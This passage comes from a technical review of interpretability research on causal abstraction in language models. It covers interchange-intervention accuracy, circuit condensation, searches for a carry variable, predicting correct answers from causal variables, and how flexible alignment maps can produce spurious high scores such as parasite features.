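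The first result is weak evidence about where the improvement began, because the object-fetching heads come last and their output in Goat already reflects any improvement in earlier heads. The gain from the position heads shows that part of the improvement was present before the model fetched the object. Also, the inserted activity came from the larger circuits, which include heads outside Llama's original 72.

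Prakash and colleagues conclude that further training strengthened an existing mechanism without replacing it. They studied one task and did not track how the models changed during fine-tuning. Arithmetic training also changed many other things in the models, so the comparison can't show that better handling of positions was the only cause of the higher accuracy.

### Higher alignment without higher accuracy

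Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to carry out an ability through fewer connections. The procedure can raise IIA while accuracy stays about the same. It treats a model as a graph whose connections run from each component to later ones, 2,041 of them in GPT-2 small, and repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each open connection matters, and close the least important 30%. A closed connection carries activity from a corrupted prompt with a different answer.
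2. Freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights until the reduced model's word probabilities resemble those of the original model.
3. Keep the cut if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and prediction of general text gets no more than 5% worse. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The loop ends when no further cut passes. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small kept a median of 58 connections and 24 attention heads, 17 of which have a known role in the published circuit.

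Senthil Kumar then used swaps to test two variables of the published algorithm. The output variable is the name that the name-mover heads send to the model's output. The intermediate variable is the information that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The table gives IIA for 200 prompt pairs in each of three runs.

| Swapped variable | Condensed circuit | Accuracy-matched circuit | Unmodified model |
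|---|---|---|---|
| output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| intermediate | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| intermediate, random connections | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

To make the accuracy-matched circuit, Senthil Kumar ranked the connections in the original GPT-2, without changing its weights, and kept just enough of them to match the condensed circuit's accuracy on test sentences. This took 61 heads. Although the two circuits are about equally accurate, their IIA for the intermediate variable differs by almost 20 percentage points. The unmodified model is slightly more accurate than either circuit and has the lowest IIA of the three.

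The original weights are also the same in the last two columns, so IIA rose from 0.645 to 0.735 only because the accuracy-matched circuit had fewer open connections. In the whole model, other routes can probably still carry information from the base to the name movers after a swap, which would weaken the swap's effect. Closing those routes gives the S-inhibition heads more influence. IIA for the output variable barely differs because the swap comes so late that little can compensate for it.

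The condensed circuit is even smaller, which may explain part of its lead in IIA. When Senthil Kumar cut the accuracy-matched circuit to the same number of connections, its task accuracy fell to chance in two of the three runs. In the third, its task accuracy was 0.885 and its IIA was 0.845, compared with an IIA of 0.965 for the condensed circuit. The condensed circuit therefore kept some advantage at equal size, but the two circuits no longer matched in accuracy and only one run could be compared.

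Condensation rewards the model for giving its original answer while closed connections carry activity from another prompt. Unlike IIT, it never trains on the algorithm's counterfactual outputs. Training this way should make the answer depend almost entirely on the connections left open, which also makes swaps there more effective. The comparison does not include the trained model with all its connections open, so it cannot separate the effect of the new weights from that of closing connections.

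The results show that IIA for a meaningful variable can change considerably while task accuracy stays nearly fixed. However, condensation made the models worse at predicting a separate collection of text, raising perplexity by a median of 9% across all the models and tasks in the study.

### The search for a carry variable

The algorithm for written addition is familiar, but its variables may be much harder to find than those in the IOI experiments, where researchers already knew which heads to test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one taken after training on example answers and the final one, taken after further training on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Of the 290 problems that both checkpoints completed, the earlier one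 solved 89.0% and the final one 93.1% when they wrote out their reasoning.

At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71.1% at the earlier checkpoint and 73.8% at the final one. Always choosing the more common value would have scored 57.3%. Two-thirds of the way through the written solution, the probes' average accuracy was only 57.2% and 60.8%. The carry was therefore about equally readable at both checkpoints, but hardly readable partway through the solution.

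To test whether the models used it, Dalton paired problems in which changing the carry should alter one digit of the answer. In one pair, the first problem is 2314 + 1523 = 3837, where the units add up to 7 and nothing carries over. The source problem is 4609 + 3158 = 7767, where the units add up to 17, so the last digit is again 7 but there is a carry of 1. Replacing only the carry in the first problem with the one from the source should change the answer to 3847, while copying the whole source would give 7767.

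Dalton used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap, and trained it on 1,024 pairs. For each checkpoint, the best intervention was at layer 7, just before the calculation of the affected column, and covered about half of the 4,096 coordinates. On 64 new pairs, the intervention produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) at the earlier checkpoint and eight (12.5%) at the final one.

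The rise may not reflect better alignment after further training, because each figure comes from a separate search that mostly failed. At the earlier checkpoint, the swap also changed other digits in more than a third of cases. IIA is too low at both checkpoints for the experiment to show much about whether alignment tracks accuracy.

Other interventions did no better. Shifting activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than shifting them by the same amount along random directions. Replacing the layer 27 activations at the eight tokens before the column's calculation did not produce the full predicted answer in any of 64 pairs.

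One possible reason is that the carry also appears in the written solution, where later tokens can attend to it again. Dalton blocked attention to the statement that applies a carry, and this disrupted later answers little more than blocking a random statement did. Blocking the preceding statement as well, which usually establishes the carry, disrupted the final checkpoint significantly more than blocking a random pair did. But it also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry cannot explain all of the disruption.

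The written solutions also account for much of the difference in performance. In a separate test on 100 problems, both checkpoints did better when they continued from the final checkpoint's solutions. The earlier checkpoint answered 89 problems correctly when continuing from its own solutions and 96 from the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint answered 91 correctly from the earlier checkpoint's solutions and 95 from its own.

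Dalton concludes that the results do not support the simple account that later training adds an easily isolated carry variable. A carry variable could still exist, but be spread over more tokens or layers or have a non-linear form. The search may also have tested the wrong places or settled on a poor rotation, or the model might not divide the calculation into carries as the algorithm does. The failure to find the carry would be more informative if a search of the same model found another variable, such as one of the input digits. Dalton also does not attribute the differences between checkpoints to a particular kind of training, because the data and other settings changed along with the method.

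## Using causal variables to predict which answers are correct

Further training changes many things in a model at once, so it is hard to attribute a gain in accuracy to one variable. Another approach is to keep the model fixed and compare the inputs it answers correctly with those it gets wrong. If the model computes a variable properly when it is right but not when it is wrong, researchers could use that variable to predict which answers are correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

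### Tasks and variables

| Task | What the model has to do | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the person who receives an object | whether the answer is the first or second name |
| PriceTag | decide whether a price lies between two bounds | two variables, one for each bound |
| RAVEL | name the country a city is in | the country |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice exam questions | the position of the chosen option |
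| UnlearnHP | obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | whether to refuse |

Earlier studies had proposed all these variables. In the first two tasks, the variables are part of an algorithm that fully determines the answer. In MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the variable captures only the multiple-choice format, not the subject knowledge needed to answer, such as law or algebra.

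For each task, Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the variable's subspace. They trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

### Counterfactual simulation

The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable from a new prompt has the expected effect in prompts the model is known to handle well.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
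2. Choose several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. These are the bases, and the new prompt is the source.
3. Perform an interchange intervention on the variable's subspace for each base.
4. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer to each base should be after the swap.
5. Count how often the model gives that answer. The higher the share, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

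With $k$ bases, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{predicted answer } i\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Another version of the method uses the probabilities of the first few tokens of the predicted answer.

Suppose the new prompt is an IOI sentence in which Ben and Lucy are at work and Ben gives someone a drink. The model correctly answers "Lucy", the second name, so its position variable should have the value "second". A swap should make the model choose the second name in every base:

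| Base | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and Nina are at work, and Omar gives the drink | Nina | Nina |
| Ruth and Carl are at work, and Carl gives the drink | Ruth | Carl |

If the model gives the predicted name for nine of ten bases, the score is 0.9. If the model found the right position but answered "Ben" because a later step failed, that answer would imply the value "first", while the swaps would still transfer "second". Few answers would then match the prediction, and the low score would correctly indicate a mistake.

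The method can miss a mistake in the variable. If the model wrongly computed "first" and then answered "Ben", its variable and answer would match, and the score would be high. A researcher can avoid this by taking the expected value from the prompt instead of from the model's answer. Huang and colleagues mention both options for IOI. But taking the value from the prompt requires solving the problem first. This works for studying whether variables correlate with success, but it makes prediction unnecessary, because anyone who has solved the problem can check the model's answer directly.

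### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation needs an extra run of the model for every base. The second method, value probing, avoids this by reading the variable directly. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on correctly answered prompts to tell the variable's values apart. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. For example, the score is 0.95 if the classifier assigns "second" a probability of 0.95, but only 0.55 if it assigns two values probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

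The score depends on how clearly the model encodes some value, even if that value is wrong. Huang and colleagues expect low scores when activations fall between two values or outside the range of all known values. The second prediction is less certain, because a linear classifier often assigns higher confidence to activations further from its boundary.

### Results on familiar and altered prompts

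One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens. Another was a correctness probe, a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Its input was the activations at the last token of the prompt, regardless of their causal role. Unlike the probe, the two new methods don't need examples of wrong answers.

The researchers compared the methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results on prompts of the same kind as those used to find the variables. For the confidence and simulation methods, it shows the best version for each task.

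| Task | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| RAVEL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

Counterfactual simulation beat both baselines on only two of the five tasks. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so the correctness probe was already using that token.

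The differences were larger when the researchers changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the language of the names. The model's accuracy fell after each change. The table shows seven of the ten changes they tested.

| Change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names of Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
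| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| RAVEL, example cities all in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

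Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The gain was large for the Chinese names but only three or four points for the RAVEL template, the extra MMLU option and the reworded UnlearnHP question. On longer Harry Potter passages, confidence scored seven points higher than counterfactual simulation. Value probing was much less reliable. Its low scores on RAVEL may be due to the number of possible values, since the data cover 158 countries.

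In another RAVEL experiment, simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the change. Each prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation predicted its mistakes almost equally well, scoring 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.739, but simulation still scored 0.931.

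These scores come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but mistakes can be much rarer in practice. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model failed only 4% of the time. Suppose a warning system flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one warning in seven would be correct.

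### What the variables add

The model stays fixed, so these results cannot be explained by representations and performance both improving over training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The results link the state of a variable on a prompt to success on that prompt. But unfamiliar names or wording could disrupt both the variable and other parts of the calculation, so the variable may not be what causes the mistake. The swaps only move activity from a new prompt into prompts that the model got right. Researchers could test the causal claim by inserting the right value into a failed prompt and checking whether the answer becomes correct.

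Huang and colleagues also compared subspaces with different interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On familiar prompts, subspaces with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but once IIA was close to 1, further increases did not improve them. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right. A variable that is essential to the task may therefore be of little use for predicting mistakes that arise later.

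Researchers can sometimes make useful predictions without intervening on a network. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognize balanced parentheses, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict how the networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs just by observing the networks' attention patterns.

Counterfactual simulation also needs a known algorithm and enough correct answers to locate the algorithm's variables. On MMLU, a partial algorithm was enough to partly predict which answers were correct, but on familiar questions it did no better than the model's confidence.

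### Judging computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to two other models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each one was correct. These answers were checked by running the programs on standard tests. Both models had mediocre accuracy, between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

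The causal variable was the verdict itself. The researchers looked for it in a six-dimensional subspace, again using only cases the model had judged correctly. They then tested whether a method trained on programs in one language could predict which verdicts on programs in another language were correct.

For Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation and value probing both scored 0.728 after the change of language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary correctness probe and 0.643 for confidence. Value probing scored an average of 0.042 higher than the best non-causal method (95% CI ±0.021). Value probes on random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions cannot explain the gain.

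Neither causal method had a significant lead for gpt-oss. Moving from algorithmic puzzles to practical programming tasks was harder still. All the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.49, while confidence scored 0.552. The causal methods also had no advantage for either model in predicting whether the program itself worked.

Much of Qwen3-Coder's gain came from identifying problems on which the model's judgments were poor. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62. The link between the variable and individual successes was therefore weaker than the overall scores suggest.

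In gpt-oss, value probing did not predict correctness better at layers with higher IIA. At layers where 91% to 95% of swaps had the intended effect, it scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after a change of language, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 at two earlier layers where 54% to 64% of swaps did. This is less surprising for a verdict than for an intermediate step such as a carry, because a subspace can control whether the model answers "yes" without containing any information about whether "yes" is right.

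### Several algorithms for one task

A model can also be right on inputs where it does not use the expected variable. In PriceTag, Llama seems to skip the upper bound if the price is already below the lower one, but it still answers correctly.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a larger example. The model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" with more than 98% accuracy. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps usually worked for statements at the beginning or end of the list but often failed for those in the middle. They worked in both directions for only 24% of all pairs of prompts.

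The researchers sorted the prompts into those that the algorithm described well and those that it did not, then trained a classifier to predict a new prompt's group from the model's internal features. Among new prompts that the classifier assigned to the first group, 97% of pairs passed. The method can thus predict where an algorithm applies, but it doesn't predict mistakes because it uses only correctly answered prompts. If counterfactual simulation relied on position alone, it would probably give low scores to many correct answers about the middle of the list.

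Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, propose two more ways a model could find the answer. In the lexical mechanism, it stores the word in the question, "cup", and looks for the statement that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, it stores a pointer to the answer itself, "John". Each mechanism has its own causal variable, so a test based only on position could wrongly count it as a failure when the model finds the answer another way.

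One solution is to assign different algorithms to different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In the middle layers, no single description, such as "the first two numbers have been added", was fully accurate. For each of several algorithms, they searched for the largest set of inputs on which its swaps reached a chosen IIA. They assigned any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that specifies only the final sum. Because this algorithm always fits but doesn't explain how the model computes the sum, the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms measures how much the combined description explains.

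On a second task, the model evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap to succeed, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. When they required an IIA of only 0.8, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them brought no benefit. Part of the gain under the stricter requirement comes from choosing the best algorithm for each input after seeing the swap results. The model answered every input correctly in both tasks, so these experiments could not test whether it makes mistakes on inputs that no algorithm fits.

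## High alignment scores without the algorithm

The success of a swap depends on both the network and the alignment map, which determines what the swap changes. A flexible enough map can produce the predicted answer almost by itself, so IIA can be high in a network that does not use the algorithm. Recent work shows that this can happen in theory with any network, and in practice with untrained networks and even with simple linear maps.

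### One network, any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel prove a theorem about alignment maps that may be any invertible function. Under five conditions, some map of this kind gives a perfect match between a network and any algorithm that produces the same answers on ordinary inputs. The algorithm's intermediate steps make no difference. The conditions are:

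1. It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts, and for images of a fixed size with a limited number of colours.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer still contains the whole input in some form.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations from which the remaining layers clearly prefer that answer.
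4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and to leave at least one coordinate per layer unused.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are realistic. The researchers prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second condition if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they tested. Some language models can fail the third condition because their last layer can never rank certain words first, but earlier research suggests this is rare.

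The proof treats the alignment map as a lookup table. In the adding network, let the variable be S = a + b, the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 9. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can give each hidden state a unique code number and write it into every new coordinate. There are enough codes because the real numbers, unlike the inputs, are too numerous to list. For example, the base could become (0.123, 0.123) and the source (0.459, 0.459), where the first coordinate stands for S.

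Swapping S gives (0.459, 0.123). No ordinary input has this combination of codes, so the inverse map can send it to any unused hidden state. The two codes identify both inputs, and the algorithm's answer after the swap is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The third condition guarantees that some hidden state leads to 12. A tiny change to a state that clearly leads to 12 doesn't alter the answer, so infinitely many states lead to 12, and the inverse map sends the swapped codes to an unused one.

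An algorithm that computes b + c first would output 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 after the same swap. A second map can send the same combination of codes to a hidden state that leads to 15. Both maps have an IIA of 100%, even if the network computes neither sum. A map can be built to produce the desired results for swaps, but it must return unswapped hidden states unchanged, so the theorem requires that the network already solve the task.

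A rotation doesn't allow this freedom, because its angles determine where every combination of coordinates goes, including combinations that no ordinary input produces. But researchers who allow only rotations or other linear maps assume that networks store variables in a linear form, and there is evidence that some do not. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted map may miss a real variable, an unrestricted one can find any variable, and there is no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

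### High IIA in untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it from a limited number of examples. To test this, the researchers used maps made from reversible residual networks, whose layers can be undone exactly. Adding layers or neurons makes these maps more flexible.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task from the 2023 DAS experiments. The trained networks answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. When the alignment map was a rotation, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply at the third layer, as it had in 2023. When the map was a ten-layer non-linear network, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The apparent loss of the two equalities at the third layer therefore depended on the type of map.

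One algorithm, whose variable was the identity of the first object, still failed, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the network contained this information but the map was too small to extract it. The maps researchers train in practice are therefore less powerful than those in the theorem.

In networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that computes both equalities. That score is the best of five runs, on a task where guessing is right about half the time.

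The results were even more extreme on the IOI task. The variable was whether the person giving something was named first or second. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is Kristi, who was named second. The researchers swapped activations in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

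After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights could do the task, but the algorithm could also be aligned with the two smaller models. IIA in the smaller models was lower after training than before. The researchers suggest that late in training, the hidden states of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

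The theorem requires a network that can do the task, so it does not cover the results from networks that cannot. A network that cannot do the task can still pass the test because the test swaps activations between different inputs. Even if two sentences have the names in the same order, the swap changes the activations, and the map can use that change to steer the network towards the right name. On pairs of identical sentences, where the swap changes nothing, the untrained network answers as badly as it does without a swap.

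When IIA is well above task accuracy, the map may be performing part of the task. This can happen with linear maps too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that rotations in Pythia sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, and suggests that the rotations may also "learn the task".

### Which unseen inputs expose the map

The learned maps also worked on held-out sentences, even in untrained models. A map that had only memorized its training examples should fail this test. The researchers leave open why a construction that resembles extreme overfitting generalizes.

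The maps did fail a stricter test. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low. One likely reason is that the map had learned to make the network produce particular names. A map that had isolated the order of the names should also work with new names.

Held-out data is a useful control only if it differs from the training data in the right way. A random split of sentences isn't enough, because the same names appear in both sets. To test a number variable, researchers could similarly hold out every example of some numbers, as Grant and colleagues did in their counting experiments.

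### The simplest map that works

The researchers also followed the Pythia model with 410 million weights through training. It began to improve at the IOI task around step 3,000, but the IIA of the most flexible map hardly changed:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| non-linear, eight layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| non-linear, four layers | mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
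| non-linear, one or two layers | eventually perfect |
| rotation | rises roughly with task accuracy and is nearly perfect only in the fully trained model |

A researcher who applied the eight-layer map to the model's checkpoints would conclude that the variable was present all along, but would conclude that it formed together with the ability if they used a rotation on the same checkpoints instead.

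As training continued, simpler maps were enough for a perfect IIA. The simple network for hierarchical equality showed a similar trend. Researchers could therefore track the complexity of the map instead of IIA, by finding the smallest map at each checkpoint that reaches, for example, an IIA of 95%. A fall from eight layers to one would show that the network was computing more of the algorithm and the map less.

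Such a fall may have occurred because the network started to store the order of the names in a simpler form, or because its later layers learned to produce names so readily that almost any map could steer them to the right one. Repeating the measurement with a variable that the task does not need would help to separate these causes. If the required map became equally simple for that variable, the improvement would not be specific to the algorithm.

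The number of layers is also a crude measure of complexity, and a small map may fail only because its training got stuck. The trend isn't always smooth either, as with the dip at step 1,000. The researchers suggest that the model was then relying mainly on word frequency and largely ignoring context.

Researchers who use probes must also choose how much complexity to allow. Some plotted accuracy against complexity for a range of probes. Others added the length of the probe's description to the length of the corrections its mistakes required, so a larger probe scored better only if it shortened the corrections by more than it lengthened the description. Neither approach settled the debate about probes, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, but both could be applied to alignment maps.

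### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables but does not guarantee that the variable is real. Sutter and colleagues (2026) describe "parasite features", which combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that controls the output.

For example, suppose a network has a hidden state with two coordinates. The first encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with -2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the network never uses it. The second encodes number, with -1 for singular and 1 for plural, and it alone determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". The base sentence is about one man, so its hidden state is (-2, -1). The source sentence is about one woman, so its hidden state is (2, -1). If an experimenter replaces only the base's first coordinate with the source's, the base becomes (2, -1) and the verb is still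 "is".

Now the experimenter rotates the axes by 45 degrees and swaps the component along the diagonal. Source and base differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), and adding it to the base gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the network outputs "are". Replacing a man with a woman has changed the verb from singular to plural, so gender appears to control the verb.

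For any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

$$h_{new} = h_{base} + \langle r,\ h_{source} - h_{base}\rangle\, w$$

The swap measures the difference between source and base along the vector $r$, and changes the base along the vector $w$. Angle brackets denote the dot product. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same unit vector, but in a general linear map they can differ as long as $\langle r, w\rangle = 1$.

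This extra freedom makes parasites much easier to construct. If the gender values are only -0.5 and 0.5, the diagonal swap turns (-0.5, -1) into (0, -0.5), and the verb stays singular. But a linear map can use gender as the first coordinate and number minus four times gender as the second. The base then becomes (-0.5, 1). Replacing its first coordinate with the source's gives (0.5, 1), which converts back to a gender of 0.5 and a number of 3. Because the swap keeps the second coordinate fixed, any change in gender changes number by four times as much.

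Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always do this if three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two groups, another must control the output, and each group must be compact enough that a swap within it does not also change the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, including that the two groups be far apart compared with the values along the direction that controls the output. Gender values of -2 and 2 are far enough apart, but -0.5 and 0.5 are not.

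### Gender controls the verb, and a carry subtracts three

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and the experimenter swaps one of the two. They trained the map to make the subject's gender control the verb, a rule that no competent model of English follows, so that "The man next to the counter" would lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are".

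The score for each swap measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the swap raised the odds of the intended verb form over the original one. A score of 2.3 means the odds became about ten times as high. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, the map showed a strong effect of gender on the verb. The table shows the best layer in two other models.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear map |
|---|---|---|
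| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 (13 times the odds) | 2.46 (12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |

The spurious effect was large but weaker than the effect for genuine subject-verb agreement, which scored 4.3, or about a 74-fold change in the odds. In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation produced the spurious effect as well as the more flexible map did, which may mean that rotations also find spurious alignments in that model.

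However, the gender rule fails a full test of causal abstraction. If base and source are the same sentence about a woman, the rule predicts "are", but the unaltered model gives "is" a higher probability. The experiment did not count this as a failure because it counted a swap between two subjects of the same gender as a success if the odds did not change. Comparing the rule with the model's ordinary behaviour would be enough to reject the rule.

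The second example is harder to reject because the algorithm is plausible and the model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable is the carry from the units to the tens. The base 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and the source 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations. The researchers found it with the more flexible map, most reliably at layer 20.

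The researchers also trained the same map so that swapping the carry changed the answer by an amount that would be wrong in addition. With a change of 3 instead of 10, for example, the same swap would turn 91 into 88. For every amount from 1 to 9, at least 96.6% of swaps on new problems gave the intended answer. High IIA for a change of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model adds with a carry in the usual way.

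Two other tests support this interpretation. Removing the two-dimensional subspace found using the map lowered accuracy from 99.1% to only 98.8%, and removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. These results are not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a removal.

The researchers also moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For subject-verb number agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For the carry, ordinary sums lay in a middle region where the answer didn't change. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal.

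This doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which might store one in a non-linear form, but it does make negative results easier to interpret. For example, Dalton's search for a carry in Olmo mostly failed, and a more flexible map might have raised IIA without finding anything the model used.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The argument about parasite features extends an earlier one about rotations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and others described a related "interpretability illusion" in 2024. It combines a direction that varies across inputs without affecting the output with a dormant direction, which stays constant on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

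A network with three hidden neurons shows how this works. On input x, the first neuron holds x, the second is always 0 and the third holds x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network returns x without using the first neuron. For an input of 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 3 they are (3, 0, 3). Replacing the first run's component along the diagonal of the first two neurons with the second run's gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 + 1 = 3. The output changes as if this had transferred x, although the network normally carries x to the output only through the third neuron.

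Makelov and colleagues argued that such results are misleading because they rely on directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a real variable may also lie partly along such directions. If an early layer stores a count equally in two neurons and a later layer uses only one of them, the count still lies along the diagonal of the two, but half of that representation has no effect on the output. Finding a component with no effect therefore can't show that a variable is false. Wu and others also suggested that the illusions Makelov and colleagues described may result from particular ways of evaluating swaps.

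Sutter and colleagues accept that using an ignored direction isn't a problem in itself. They object that the swap connects two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal calculation. This can happen even when the model normally uses both directions. For example, gender affects which pronoun a model chooses in ordinary sentences, and number affects its verbs.

This objection depends on being able to tell when two directions are unrelated. The researchers have no formal definition of this for deep networks, but they offer two signs and consider either one sufficient in general. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number. The second is that moving along one direction does not change how the other affects the output. The first sign does not apply to the carry, because the tens digit depends on it. The conclusion about the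 carry rests on the geometry, the removal test and the success with changes of 1 to 9.

It is reasonable to defend restricted maps on the grounds that they can fail, because a high IIA is more informative from a method that often gives a low one. Rotations did not find the carry in Llama, and in the untrained 410-million-weight Pythia model they did not reach the nearly perfect IIA that the eight-layer map did. But the gender results show that a high IIA from a restricted map does not guarantee that the network uses the algorithm, and the two linear maps that fit rival counting algorithms equally well also suggest this.

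### Activations outside their normal range

In the network with three neurons, the swap set the second neuron to 1, although it is 0 on every ordinary input. The later layers then responded to a state they would otherwise never receive. In 2025, Grant and three other researchers called such states divergent representations. As Sutter and colleagues explain, Grant's group distinguishes harmless divergence, which only affects directions that the network ignores, from pernicious divergence, which activates parts of the calculation that ordinary inputs would not.

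Comparing swapped hidden states with ordinary ones can reveal this. In the gender example, the result was (0, 1), and no ordinary sentence has a gender value of 0. But a number value of 1 is common, so the swapped state would seem normal to an experimenter who looked only at number, the coordinate that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues note that parasites may be difficult to detect because other inputs may produce hidden states in the same region.

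Measuring how far a swapped hidden state is from ordinary ones can't rule out a lookup table either. The proof needs only an unused hidden state that leads to the right answer, and infinitely many of these lie very close to ordinary states. A swapped state far outside the normal range is suspicious, but one inside it doesn't show that the network uses the variable.

### Controls for comparing checkpoints

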